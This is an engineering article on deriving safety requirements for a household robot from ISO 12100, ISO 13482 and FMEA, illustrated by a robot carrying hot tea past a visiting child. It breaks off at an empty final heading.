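# Deriving household robot safety requirements from hazard analysis and service-robot standards

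## How risk assessment under ISO 12100 turns a hazard into a requirement

A household robot moves about a home and handles the things in it, such as plates, laundry and medicine. Before a manufacturer sells one, its engineers have to write safety requirements, which state what the robot must do and what it must never do, in terms that a tester can check. Engineers usually draw on general methods for assessing the risk of machinery, a standard for service robots, hazard-analysis techniques from older industries and records of how people get hurt at home.

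Most of this expertise comes from work on machines with a short, fixed list of jobs. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list, because a language model works out what to do for each new instruction. How far the expert sources apply to such a robot is still an open question, and the answer differs for each source.

The most general source is ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in November 2010 for designers of all kinds of machinery. It merged three older standards without technical change. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts the text unchanged as a national standard.

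### The vocabulary

ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazard may be there all the time, like a hot surface, or appear without warning, like a part that snaps off. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard, and a hazardous event is one that can cause harm. Hot tea on the counter of an empty kitchen is only a hazard. A child wandering in creates a hazardous situation, and the cup tipping over is a hazardous event. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

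Intended use is use that follows the manufacturer's instructions. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", such as a toddler hanging from the robot's arm.

ISO 12100 does not cover harm to domestic animals, property or the environment. A manufacturer who wants the risk assessment to include a robot spilling tea on a cat or a carpet, for example, has to add those harms itself.

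### Where ISO 12100 sits among the standards

ISO sorts machinery safety standards into three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, give concepts and methods for all machinery. Type-B standards each cover one safety aspect, such as surface temperature or noise, or one kind of safeguard, such as interlocks. Type-C standards set detailed requirements for a particular machine or group of machines, and they take precedence where they differ from the other two types. ISO 13482 sets such requirements for service robots. The draft of its next edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), arranges the clauses for many hazards in the order of risk reduction that ISO 12100 lays down.

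The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 is still current in October 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), the first draft of its replacement failed at CEN, the European standards body, and the second failed at both CEN and ISO. Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026) reports that ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a third draft on 20 July 2026, so voting should close at about 12 October. Even if the vote is favourable, publication would still be some months away, so engineers designing a robot now have to work from the 2010 text.

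### The example household and the limits of the machine

Suppose an adult in the house tells a wheeled robot with one arm, weighing about 30 kg, to clear the dinner table and bring a cup of tea to the grandmother, who is sitting in an armchair in the next room. A three-year-old is visiting. Safety engineers might call the child a non-user occupant, because she doesn't give the robot instructions and has no training in being near it.

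In the text of ISO 12100 that Standards Malaysia adopted, the designer takes five steps in a fixed order: determine the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and reduce it. The first four steps make up risk assessment. The designer then repeats the process separately for each hazard and each condition of use, because a protective measure can create a new hazard. The process is based on the assumption that a hazard left unaddressed will eventually hurt someone.

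"Limits" means the boundaries within which the designer promises safety. Use limits cover the intended use, foreseeable misuse, the machine's operating modes, and users' age, strength, eyesight, hearing and training. They also cover people who do not operate the machine, and ISO names visitors and members of the public "including children". So the three-year-old belongs in the analysis from the start, even though she may be in the house only one afternoon a month.

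Space limits describe how far the machine moves and how much room people need around it. For the tea run, these include the route from kitchen to armchair, the reach of the arm, and doorways where a child and a robot cannot pass each other. Time limits cover how long the machine and its parts last and how often they need service. Rubber gripper pads lose their hold over the years, and if the designer sets no replacement interval, the robot will eventually drop a cup. A last group of limits includes the properties of the materials that the machine processes, such as the hot tea this robot carries.

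### Finding the hazard

To identify hazards, the designer first lists the operations the machine will perform and the tasks people will perform around it, through every phase of its life from transport and installation to scrapping. (In ISO's usage a "task" is always something a person does, which fits a press with an operator better than a robot sold to do tasks itself.) The designer then considers the machine working normally, the machine malfunctioning, and people behaving in unplanned ways, whether from carelessness, from reflex, or because they are children.

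ISO provides lists of example hazards but warns that they are not exhaustive. Two of the examples apply to the tea. The thermal hazards include objects or materials at high temperature, with scalds as one possible consequence, and the mechanical hazards include falling objects. An entry for the household might give the hazard as hot liquid in an open cup and the hazardous situation as the child being within reach of the cup or underneath it. The hazardous events would include the gripper losing its hold, the robot braking hard enough to spill the tea, and the child pulling at the arm or the cup. Only the first suggests a fault, since the robot may be working as designed in the other two.

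### Estimating the risk

ISO treats risk as a function of the severity of the harm (S) and the probability that it occurs (P), or risk = f(S, P). That probability depends on a person's exposure to the hazard (E), the occurrence of a hazardous event (O) and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm (A), or P = g(E, O, A). ISO gives no formula for f or g. It lists factors to weigh under each element, refers designers to a separate technical report (ISO/TR 14121-2) for practical methods, and acknowledges that many assessments can only be qualitative. A qualitative estimate for the tea might look like this.

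| Element | Factors to weigh | Judgement for the tea during a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Slight injury, serious injury or death; one person or several | Serious, one child. A cup at table height is level with her chest. |
| Exposure | Time in the danger zone, frequency, number of people | High. She roams freely and the robot's route crosses the room she plays in. |
| Hazardous event | Reliability data, accident history, comparison with similar machines | Credible. Three separate causes, and no accident history for this robot. |
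| Avoidance | Speed of onset, awareness, agility, experience | Poor. A spill is sudden and she does not know that tea burns. |

Each of these entries is a judgement that someone could dispute. ISO asks for both the most likely severity and the highest foreseeable one, even if the latter is improbable. A designer who has not checked burn statistics to see whether a single cup of tea could kill a small child should leave the entry open rather than write "serious".

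The designer has to assess exposure separately for each condition of use, and "small child in the house" is one of those conditions. The child's exposure is high during her visit, even if she comes only once a month and the tea run lasts two minutes. Averaging her exposure over the year would wrongly make the risk seem negligible. ISO also cautions designers twice that an absence of recorded accidents is no evidence of low risk, and a new kind of robot will have no accident record however dangerous it is.

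The designer then evaluates the risk, deciding whether it is low enough to leave alone. ISO gives no numerical threshold. It calls for risk reduction that at least meets the law and takes account of the state of the art. The designer must also have considered all operating conditions, reduced risks to the lowest practicable level, and dealt with any new hazards that the protective measures introduced. A risk of serious injury, from predictable causes, to a child who cannot protect herself clearly fails that test.

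One of the disputes holding up the new edition is also about how to describe an acceptable level of risk. The third draft defines "tolerable risk" partly by the current values of society, with the law as a minimum. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports that European trade unions object because the EU's Machinery Regulation does not recognise that notion and refers instead to "residual risk", the risk left after protective measures. IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised* reports a related worry from France's labour ministry, that a designer could declare a risk tolerable and so skip the reduction process. This worry applies to household robots too, since the adult who buys one may be content with a risk that falls on somebody else's child.

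### Reducing the risk, in a fixed order

Standards Malaysia's text gives three kinds of protective measure and the order for applying them. The first is inherently safe design, which removes or reduces the hazard by changing the machine or the way people interact with it. The second is safeguarding, such as guards and devices that detect people. The third is information for use, including warnings and instructions, which may not replace the other two. This order is used because a property of the machine itself tends to stay effective, while even a good safeguard can fail or someone can bypass it, and people may not follow instructions.

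The most thorough design measure would be a robot that never carries hot drinks. This would remove the hazard from the robot, but someone would most likely carry the tea through the same room by hand instead. Serving cooler tea is another option and the only measure considered here that mainly lowers the severity of harm, though the grandmother may object to it.

Suppose the designer keeps the tea hot and the cup open, and limits how the robot moves. Under a steady acceleration *a*, the surface of a liquid tilts until its slope equals *a*/*g*, with *g* at 9.8 m/s². In a cup 8 cm across and filled to 1 cm below the rim, the tea reaches the rim when 4 cm × *a*/*g* = 1 cm, or at about 2.5 m/s². A sudden stop can make the liquid swing up to about twice as high as a steady acceleration would, so the usable limit is nearer 1.2 m/s². At that deceleration, the robot needs about 42 cm to stop from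 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, and about 4 cm from 0.3 m/s. The lower speed also reduces its kinetic energy in a collision from 15 joules to about 1.4.

The calculation also shows a conflict between two protective measures. An emergency stop that keeps the robot from hitting the child may throw the tea over her, which is the kind of side effect ISO tells designers to look for. Driving at 0.3 m/s largely resolves the conflict because the robot can then stop gently within a short distance, but it does not protect a child who grabs the cup.

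A closed, latched carrier built into the robot guards against spills caused by braking, a slipping grip or a grabbing hand. The tea is just as hot, but the carrier reduces the probability of a hazardous event during the journey. A risk remains when the carrier has to open at the armchair.

A safeguard can reduce the child's exposure by using sensors that detect people to keep the carrier locked while anyone but the grandmother is close by. However, the sensors can miss a child behind the armchair. ISO also tells designers to consider the incentive to defeat a protective measure, for instance when it interferes with what the user wants to do. The adults would often have that incentive, because the robot would keep the tea locked whenever a child was playing nearby on the rug.

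Information for use might include an instruction for adults to keep small children away during the handover, and the robot might sound a tone before it opens the carrier. These measures affect only the possibility of avoidance, and they can protect the three-year-old only through an adult who has read the manual or understands the tone.

### The written requirement

After these steps the entry for spilled tea can become something a tester can check:

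> The robot shall transport drinks only in the closed carrier. With the robot lying on its side, a full carrier shall leak no more than 5 ml in 10 seconds. The robot shall not unlock the carrier while moving, or while it detects anyone other than the recipient within 1.5 m. If anyone else comes within that distance before the cup has left the carrier, the robot shall close and lock the carrier within one second.

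The figures are illustrative. The 1.5 m allows half a metre for the child's reach and one metre for the distance she might walk in the second that the lid takes to close. Burn data and trials would have to support both that figure and the 5 ml. The last sentence of the requirement also creates a new hazard, because a lid that closes within a second can trap the grandmother's fingers. The designer adds this to the hazard list and repeats the assessment.

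The requirement uses the word "drinks" because "hot drinks" would require the robot to judge temperature, and "when serving tea" would not cover the other half of the instruction, in which the robot clears half-finished cups from the dinner table past the same child.

Under ISO 12100, the designer then documents the limits and assumptions, the hazards, the data and their uncertainty, the protective measures and the residual risks. Here the residual risk is that, once the grandmother has taken her tea, there is an open cup beside the armchair while the child is still in the room. The standard does not require the manufacturer to supply this file with the machine, so a family may learn of the remaining risk only from the instructions.

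The procedure worked here because the example fixed the job in advance. The designer knew about the tea, so tea went into the limits, then into the hazard list and finally into a rule about drinks. That rule doesn't cover a bowl of soup or a pan of hot fat, which the same adult could ask for next. ISO 12100 builds this foreknowledge into its basic terms. It defines a machine as an assembly of parts "joined together for a specific application", and it requires the instruction handbook to give the comprehensive range of applications for which the machine is intended. Foreseeable misuse widens the range somewhat, but asking for soup is hardly misuse of a robot sold to do whatever its owner asks. A manufacturer can narrow the intended use on paper, and ISO's procedure lets a designer go back and set the limits again, but a sentence in the manual does not stop the robot from fetching the soup.

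The third draft, as Certifico reproduces it, keeps the phrase about a specific application but brings artificial intelligence into the scope. IBF Solutions notes that the draft also counts restrictions on the use of AI among the use limits and adds "unintended self-developing behaviour" to the list of machine states to consider. The latter addition is aimed at machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, but a home robot that has learned nothing can still encounter hazards its designer did not list when someone asks it to do something new.

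## What ISO 13482 lists and requires for robots in the home

Under ISO 12100, each manufacturer has to work out which hazards its machine brings. For robots in the home, a committee of robot specialists has already done part of that work in ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots. The standard lists hazards, sets requirements for dealing with each of them, and specifies how reliable a robot's safety functions have to be. Its first edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), still relies on ISO 12100 and applies all of its requirements to the risk assessment.

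### Two editions

The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", which ISO defines as service robots whose actions directly improve people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. It focuses on three types. A person carrier robot transports people. A physical assistant robot adds to a person's abilities, for instance as a wearable suit. A mobile servant robot moves around to do serving tasks, such as handling objects or exchanging information. The robot that carries the grandmother's tea is of this type. The edition does not apply to toys, to industrial, medical or military robots, to robots that fly or travel on water, or to anything faster than 20 km/h.

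ISO is preparing a second edition of the standard. It put a draft to the vote between August and November 2024 and registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed the new edition as in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition, last confirmed in 2020, remained current. The 2024 draft shows what the committee intends, but its wording can change before publication.

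The draft extends the standard to service robots in general, including stationary ones and those for professional use. It drops person carriers, covers wearable robots in more detail, and adds clauses on cyber security, data protection and robots that use lifts. ISO excludes cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards, but includes a robot with several intended uses if one of them falls within the scope. A robot that vacuums and also fetches tea would therefore still be covered if its manufacturer sold it as a vacuum cleaner.

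The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 concentrated on hazards to people but also covered domestic animals and property "where appropriate", and the robot's intended use determined which of them needed protection. The scope of the 2024 draft no longer mentions animals or property, and ISO describes it as "limited primarily to human safety".

Under the 2014 text, a risk assessment could treat the family's cat as something the robot has to detect and stop for, whereas under the draft a manufacturer could probably leave the cat out unless someone might trip over it. The word "primarily" leaves some room, and manufacturers can still do more than the standard requires. The narrower scope matters most for robots that handle many kinds of object, because many of their mistakes, such as putting a wooden bowl through the dishwasher, will damage the home without injuring anyone. The draft gives manufacturers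 little reason to prevent such mistakes.

### The list of hazards

Annex A of the 2014 edition lists significant hazards for personal care robots over about eight pages. ISO derived the list from the general list in ISO 12100, warns that it is not complete, and requires the manufacturer to identify hazards separately for each design. The body of the standard has a subclause for each family of hazards, and most of these families are also in the draft under new numbers. The examples in this table are illustrative.

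| Hazard family | 2014 edition | 2024 draft | Example for the tea-carrying robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries and stored energy | 5.2, 5.3 | 4.2 | A child touches the contacts of the charging dock. |
| Start-up and restart | 5.4 | 4.3 | The robot moves off while someone is pulling a sock out of its wheels. |
| Shape | 5.6 | 4.5 | The corner of a tray is level with a child's eyes. |
| Emissions, such as noise and heat | 5.7 | 4.7 | A motor housing gets hot enough to burn. |
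| Stress, posture and usage | 5.9 | 4.9 | The grandmother has to twist in her chair to reach the cup. |
| Motion, including stability and collisions | 5.10 | 4.10 | The robot tips over with its arm stretched out. |
| Durability | 5.11 | 4.11 | Worn gripper pads let a plate slip. |
| Autonomous decisions and actions | 5.12 | 4.12 | The robot takes a glass of cleaning fluid for water. |
| People's awareness of the robot | 5.14 | 4.13 | Someone steps back from the sink into a silent robot. |
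| Environmental conditions | 5.15 | 4.14 | The wheels lose their grip on a wet floor. |
| Localisation and navigation | 5.16 | 4.15 | The robot misjudges its position and drives towards the stairs. |

Other subclauses deal with static electricity, electromagnetic interference and moving parts.

In most of these families, the harm comes from the robot's own body: its battery, corners, weight or heat. Each edition has about eight pages on robot motion and about one on autonomous decisions. This difference suggests which hazards the committee knew how to specify, though a clause's length doesn't measure how well it works. The draft's headings for robots that people do not wear mention the load only in "instability while carrying loads", which concerns the robot falling over. Scalding tea can unbalance a robot like any other load, but the main danger of carrying it past a child is that it could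 burn the child.

The definitions in the 2014 edition have a similar gap. A "safety-related object" is a person, animal or piece of property that needs protection from harm. A "safety-related obstacle" is something that can cause harm if it comes into contact with the robot, such as a step or a glass door. A bread knife that the robot leaves on a low table fits neither definition. It is dangerous because of where the robot put it, not because it needs protection or because the robot might collide with it. ISO also defines a "safe state" as a condition of the robot itself, so a robot that has parked and switched off is in a safe state regardless of what it has left on the table.

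The risk assessment has to make up for this. ISO tells manufacturers to give particular consideration to wrong decisions by the robot, to the differing knowledge and physical condition of users "and other exposed persons", and to people or animals that move unexpectedly, for instance by jumping down in front of the robot. The visiting three-year-old falls under all of these. For mobile servant robots, ISO adds the uncertainty of the safety-related objects they will handle. Under the definition above, this fits a valuable vase better than the bread knife, although a careful manufacturer would consider both.

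The 2014 edition puts these risk assessment instructions in a separate clause. The draft has no such clause and goes straight from definitions to general safety requirements. In the draft's introduction, ISO still expects a risk assessment where a robot does not meet the listed requirements or measures.

### How a clause is built

A typical hazard subclause begins with a general statement, follows the ISO 12100 order of inherently safe design, safeguards and information for use, and ends with ways to verify the result. For battery charging, for example, the standard's design measures require contacts and plugs that prevent people from accidentally touching live parts, and a charging current as low as reasonably practicable. Safeguards include, where appropriate, supervising the charge automatically and switching the contacts on only when the robot is connected. The manual must cover the remaining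 risks.

ISO 13482 lists eight verification methods, including inspection, practical tests, measurement, examination of software and review of a task-based risk assessment. Each subclause recommends the methods that suit it. The charging requirement is easy to check because a tester can take the robot off its dock and measure the voltage across the contacts. A manufacturer may use a safety measure that the standard does not describe if it reduces the risk at least as much as the measures that the standard does describe.

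Collisions are harder, because safety depends on what the robot can sense and how soon it can stop. ISO approaches the problem by defining several spaces:

- The maximum space is everything that the robot, its arm and its load can sweep through.
- The restricted space is the part of it within which limits confine the robot, such as a software boundary that keeps it out of the nursery.
- The monitored space is where the available sensors can detect a person, an animal or property that needs protection.
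- The safeguarded space is where such a detection makes the robot respond, for example by slowing down or changing course.
- The protective stop space is where it makes the robot come to an orderly halt.

The spaces may change size as the robot moves. Suppose that the robot travels at speed *v* and brakes at *a*, that its sensors and controller take a time *t* to react, and that a child runs towards it at speed *c*. For the robot to be stationary before she reaches it, the protective stop space has to extend at least

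*d* = *c*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The first term is the distance the child covers while the robot reacts and brakes, and the other two are the distance the robot covers. If the child runs at 2 m/s and the robot reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 1.2 m/s², gently enough to keep tea in an open cup, the robot needs about 1.2 m of separation when moving at 0.3 m/s and about 3 m at 1 m/s. In many living rooms, a 3 m separation would require the robot to stand still for most of the child's visit.

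The result depends heavily on the child's speed. Machinery designers usually take approach speeds from ISO 13855. In a footnote to that reference in both editions of ISO 13482, ISO tells users to consider whether the figures suit the people the robot is for, especially children and elderly people.

### How reliable a safety function has to be

Both editions of ISO 13482 set requirements for the parts of the control system that perform safety functions, because a function such as a protective stop is of little use if its electronics often fail. They adopt the approach of two general standards, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. ISO 13849-1 grades reliability in performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest). The average probability of a dangerous failure per hour must be below one in a million at level d and below one in ten million at level e.

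A designer can use the risk graph in ISO 13849-1 to find the level that a function needs. The designer rates how serious the injury would be without the function, how often or how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm.

| Injury and exposure | Avoidance possible under some conditions | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare or brief exposure | a | b |
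| Slight injury, frequent or long exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare or brief exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent or long exposure | d | e |

The function that keeps the tea carrier locked while the robot is moving or a child is near must meet level e. The graph classes an injury as serious if it normally does not heal completely or if it is fatal. A scald counts as serious because it can leave a small child with permanent scars. The child also has high exposure during a visit and a poor chance of avoiding a spill.

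A manufacturer could argue that exposure is brief because each tea run is short, which would lower the requirement to level d and allow ten times as many dangerous failures. If a million robots each ran for an hour a day, level d would permit up to one dangerous failure of the lock per day across all of them, and level e up to one every ten days. Most of those failures would hurt nobody because no child would be nearby.

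All the annexes to the 2014 edition are informative, meaning that they offer guidance. The draft has a normative annex of about seventeen pages on the performance of safety functions, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it. Separate subclauses cover how to determine severity, probability of occurrence and possibility of avoidance, and another annex works through an example.

A required level of e can also force the designer to rewrite the function. The requirement for the carrier let it open when the recipient was the only person close by, so the robot has to tell the grandmother from the child. Recognising her is part of the safety function and would have to be as reliable as the lock. A camera and a trained neural network are unlikely to come near an error rate as low as one dangerous error in ten million hours. The ISO (2021) guidance on machine learning in machinery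 does not cover safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. A designer might instead have the carrier open only while someone holds down a button mounted too high for a three-year-old. Duplicated switches can achieve level e, but a grandmother in a low armchair may not be able to reach the button either.

A protocol from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) shows how a tester can check such a function. It covers a cart that follows a worker and might run into them when they stop. The tester first reads the manufacturer's documents to confirm that the manufacturer chose the required performance level with the risk graph or another suitable method. The tester then checks documents to confirm that the safety-related parts are independent of the ordinary controls and achieve at least the required level.

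In the practical test that follows, the tester dresses a mannequin in work trousers of an ordinary colour, pulls it along at 2 m/s with the cart following, and then stops it. The cart passes if it stops without touching the mannequin and leaves a gap of at least 30 cm.

Combining paperwork with a trial works here because everyone agrees on what the cart should do when the person in front stops. A performance level measures how dependably a safety function meets its specification, but not whether the specification covers the right situations.

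### Collisions without agreed injury limits

A designer can deal with collisions by making the robot stop in time or by making the impact too weak to injure anyone. The second approach requires knowing how much force or pressure a body can take. In the scope of the 2014 edition, ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts. It added in a note that researchers were working out figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women, and that these would appear in a future edition.

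The Russian adoption of ISO 13482, GOST R's *Роботы и робототехнические устройства. Требования безопасности для роботов по персональному уходу* (2016), reproduces the standard's bibliography. The sources include crash tests of robot arms by Sami Haddadin and colleagues, a study of injury levels for mobile robots, American rules for protecting car occupants, and a 1980 study of head impacts based on primates and human cadaver skulls. Little of this resembles a 30 kg robot bumping into a three-year-old. ISO requires manufacturers who take numerical values from other sources to validate that the values are appropriate. The rule is sensible, but it puts a heavy burden on a company that only makes robots.

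Two later documents help in part. ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, 2016) is a specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. It does not apply to robots outside industry, although some of its principles may be useful there. ISO/TR 23482-1, a technical report issued in 2020, gives methods for testing personal care robots against ISO 13482. The manufacturer still chooses the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment, which ISO accepts may call for tests that the report does not contain. Two laboratories can therefore measure a collision in the same way without agreeing on the value at which the robot fails.

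The second edition seems unlikely to close this gap. The scope of the 2024 draft no longer contains the admission about missing data, but none of the draft's eleven annex titles mentions pain or injury limits, and a full set of limits for different groups of people would probably need an annex. The subclauses on collisions and on physical contact between people and robots could contain some figures.

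### Neighbouring standards and EU law

Several other documents apply, or nearly apply, to home robots. A companion report, ISO/TR 23482-2, explains how to use ISO 13482. According to BSI, the British standards body, it includes extra help for users with little experience of risk assessment. In January 2025 Japan adopted a national standard, JSA's *サービスロボットの安全要求事項* (2025), for mobile service robots with manipulators, which are very similar to a wheeled robot with one arm. In the United States and Canada, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, including consumer models.

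A humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall when its power is cut, so an emergency stop that makes a wheeled robot safe could drop a humanoid onto a child. ISO is developing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports, from a talk by Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3, that the project was approved in May 2025 and aims for publication around May 2028. The committee is defining the standard's scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. The new standard will not directly cover home robots, because ISO describes its subject as industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. Makers of home humanoids will have to rely on ISO 13482 and apply what they can from the industrial standard.

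In the European Union, a manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The draft of ISO 13482 has one annex relating it to the Machinery Directive and another for the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, the control system of a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some degree of autonomy must not make it perform actions beyond a defined task and movement space. A manufacturer could define the tea robot's task in a sentence. For a robot that does whatever the family asks, the definition would either be so broad that it excludes nothing or rule out some of what the robot is sold to do. The manufacturer might also argue that a robot whose software stays fixed after sale is not self-evolving.

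### What the clause on autonomous decisions leaves open

The subclause of ISO 13482 on autonomous decisions comes closest to covering open-ended instructions. As with every other kind of hazard, the manufacturer must identify the hazards that wrong decisions could cause and design the robot so that the risk from them stays below a tolerable level. ISO adds that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use.

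A designer can meet this duty in broadly two ways. One is to make the robot's decision more reliable. If the robot might mistake a glass of cleaning fluid for water, the designer can add a sensor, require a label the robot can scan, or have the robot ask a person when it is unsure. The other is to limit the damage a wrong decision can do, for instance by letting the robot fill glasses only from its own water tank. Limiting the damage is usually easier to verify, because a tester can check the tank without measuring how often a camera mistakes one clear liquid for another.

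Before doing either, the manufacturer has to list the robot's decisions, identify which outcomes of each would be wrong, decide how often a wrong outcome is tolerable, and find evidence that the robot errs less often than that. This is manageable for a robot that fetches drinks, because an engineer can write tests for how it decides which vessel to take, what is in it, who asked for it and where that person is sitting.

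When the robot accepts any instruction, the list has no obvious end, and it is harder to say what counts as wrong. Suppose the father says "give her a drink too", and the robot correctly identifies the child, the teapot and a clean cup, then hands her hot tea. It has done what he asked. The manufacturer could call that decision incorrect only if it already had a rule about small children and hot drinks, and under the standard that rule has to come from the manufacturer's own risk assessment.

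Like ISO 12100, the standard assumes that the tasks are decided beforehand, since ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" without human intervention. The 2014 edition has an annex with examples of functional tasks. The closest equivalent in the draft, judging by its title, is an annex with examples of robots. ISO's guidance on machine learning excludes machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. A manufacturer could keep a general-purpose home robot within that guidance by setting limits on force, speed or the objects it may touch, but these would limit how the robot acts without specifying its tasks.

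The draft does add useful subclauses on who gives the instructions, covering robots with several command devices, protection against unauthorised use and management of access privileges. These matter more for a robot that takes spoken instructions, since a three-year-old who cannot work a control panel can still say "bring me the scissors". A manufacturer could have the robot accept instructions only from adults it recognises, or let anyone ask for a story but only adults ask for objects. Neither would help when an adult makes the unsafe request, as in the tea example.

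Verification has the same problem. Of the methods ISO 13482 lists, reviewing a task-based risk assessment seems best suited to a robot's decisions about what to hand to whom. A reviewer can confirm that the manufacturer considered tea, soup and scissors and took sensible measures for each, but cannot check how the robot would handle a request that the assessment leaves out.

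## Failure analysis with FMEA and hazards in which nothing has failed

ISO 12100 and ISO 13482 both leave the manufacturer to find the hazards specific to its design. Many engineers begin with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they ask how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen next. *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* explains that analysts break the system down into levels, look for failures at the lowest one and follow the effects upwards. In the tea-carrying robot, a drifting force sensor makes the gripper hold the cup too loosely, and the robot drops it.

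### A worksheet for the tea robot

Analysts give each failure mode one row in a worksheet. The row names the component and how it fails, then describes the effects on nearby parts and on the whole system. The team adds three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity (S) rates the worst consequence, occurrence (O) rates how often the failure is likely to happen, and detection (D) rates how likely later tests are to miss it. The row ends with a recommended action. The scores here are illustrative.

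| Component | Failure mode | Local effect | Effect on the system | S × O × D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper force sensor | Drifts and reads too high | The gripper closes too loosely | A cup of hot tea slips and scalds someone | 9 × 4 × 4 = 144 | Check the sensor against a known force |
| Wheel brake | A worn lining halves the braking force | The robot takes twice as long to stop | The robot hits a running child | 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 | Test the brake regularly |
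| Drive wheel | Hair or thread jams it | The robot pivots around the jammed wheel | The arm swings into someone | 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 | Fold the arm and cut the power |

An action needs figures before it can become a requirement. A full cup weighing 0.4 kg, held between two pads with a friction coefficient of 0.5, slips when the grip force falls below about 3.9 newtons (0.4 × 9.8 / (2 × 0.5)). If the robot aims for 8 N, a sensor that reads 4 N too high leaves almost no margin. The requirement might allow half that error:

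> The robot shall check its force sensor against a reference spring in the charging dock every day. It shall not lift a drink if the sensor reads more than 2 N too high.

A sensor that reads too low needs its own row, because the gripper would then squeeze too hard and could break a glass.

The brake figures come from the stopping calculation for ISO 13482, which assumed braking at 1.2 m/s². With half the braking force, a robot driving at 0.3 m/s has to keep nearly 1.8 m away from a running child instead of about 1.2 m. Almost all of the extra distance is what the child runs in the extra time the robot takes to stop.

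> The robot shall test its brakes before the first journey of each day, and shall not drive unless they can slow it at 1.2 m/s² or more.

The jammed wheel is dangerous because the robot pivots around it, swinging its outstretched hand. If the wheels are 40 cm apart and the free one keeps moving at 0.3 m/s, a hand 80 cm from the jammed wheel moves at 0.6 m/s, twice the robot's driving speed.

> The robot shall keep its arm folded while driving. It shall cut power to both wheels within 0.2 seconds if either stops unexpectedly.

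FMEA's main strength is that it produces specific, easily tested requirements like these three. Each component has a known function, so the team can say what counts as failing to perform it and by how much.

### Ranking the failures

Teams have traditionally multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number, RPN = S × O × D, and dealt with the highest numbers first. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes this as an integral part of FMEA in the car industry. In the worksheet above, the force sensor and the jammed wheel both have an RPN of 144, although one could permanently scar a child and the other would probably leave only a bruise.

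Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual* (2020) gives a similar example from manufacturing, in which a defect that can kill a customer has the same RPN as one that causes minor annoyance. It adds that the older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. That rule would require attention to the force sensor failure, but only because the team rated its severity 9.

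The deeper objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Another Quality Digest article explains that multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal steps and an absolute zero, such as length.

If the team's scale labeled a scarring burn 8 instead of 9, the order of injuries would be the same, but the force sensor's RPN would drop to 128 and the jammed wheel would rank first. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls this ranking method "seriously flawed" on technical grounds.

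Newer schemes avoid the multiplication. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, an American trade body, and its German counterpart VDA published a joint handbook that replaces the RPN with action priority tables (AIAG, 2019). SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduces the method. The team looks up its combination of scores in a table to find a high, medium or low priority. According to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*, the team must act on a high priority and should act on a medium one. The tables give severity the most weight, so they should put the force sensor ahead of the jammed wheel. Someone still has to judge what belongs in each cell, but the team can see that judgement in the table.

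The joint handbook also added a supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response, which covers how well a product detects and handles its own faults in use. This suits a home robot, because the force sensor will probably drift in the home, long after the factory tests.

Neither ranking method deals with how much severity depends on the task. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that puts a bottle down farther from a person so that a failure would do less harm. A loose grip that is harmless when the robot holds a sponge could be fatal when it holds a pan of hot fat. FMEA teams score the worst consequence, so if a robot may carry anything, nearly every gripper failure would get a severity of 9 or 10, and severity would no longer help the team decide which of those failures to fix first.

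### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis runs the same search backwards, starting with an unwanted event and working down through its possible causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate where any one is enough and an AND gate where several have to coincide. The minimal cut sets are the smallest sets of basic events that produce the unwanted event. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) works through a scenario in which a care robot fails to raise the alarm after a woman called Rose falls at home. The robot was out of earshot, disinfectant had damaged its sensors, and it had lost its wireless link to the home's hub. The lost link would have blocked the alarm even if the robot had heard her and its sensors had worked, so in a fault tree it forms a cut set by itself. One recommendation is that a robot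 in this position should alert a maintenance engineer through a backup channel rather than tell the resident.

### A hot cup and no failed part

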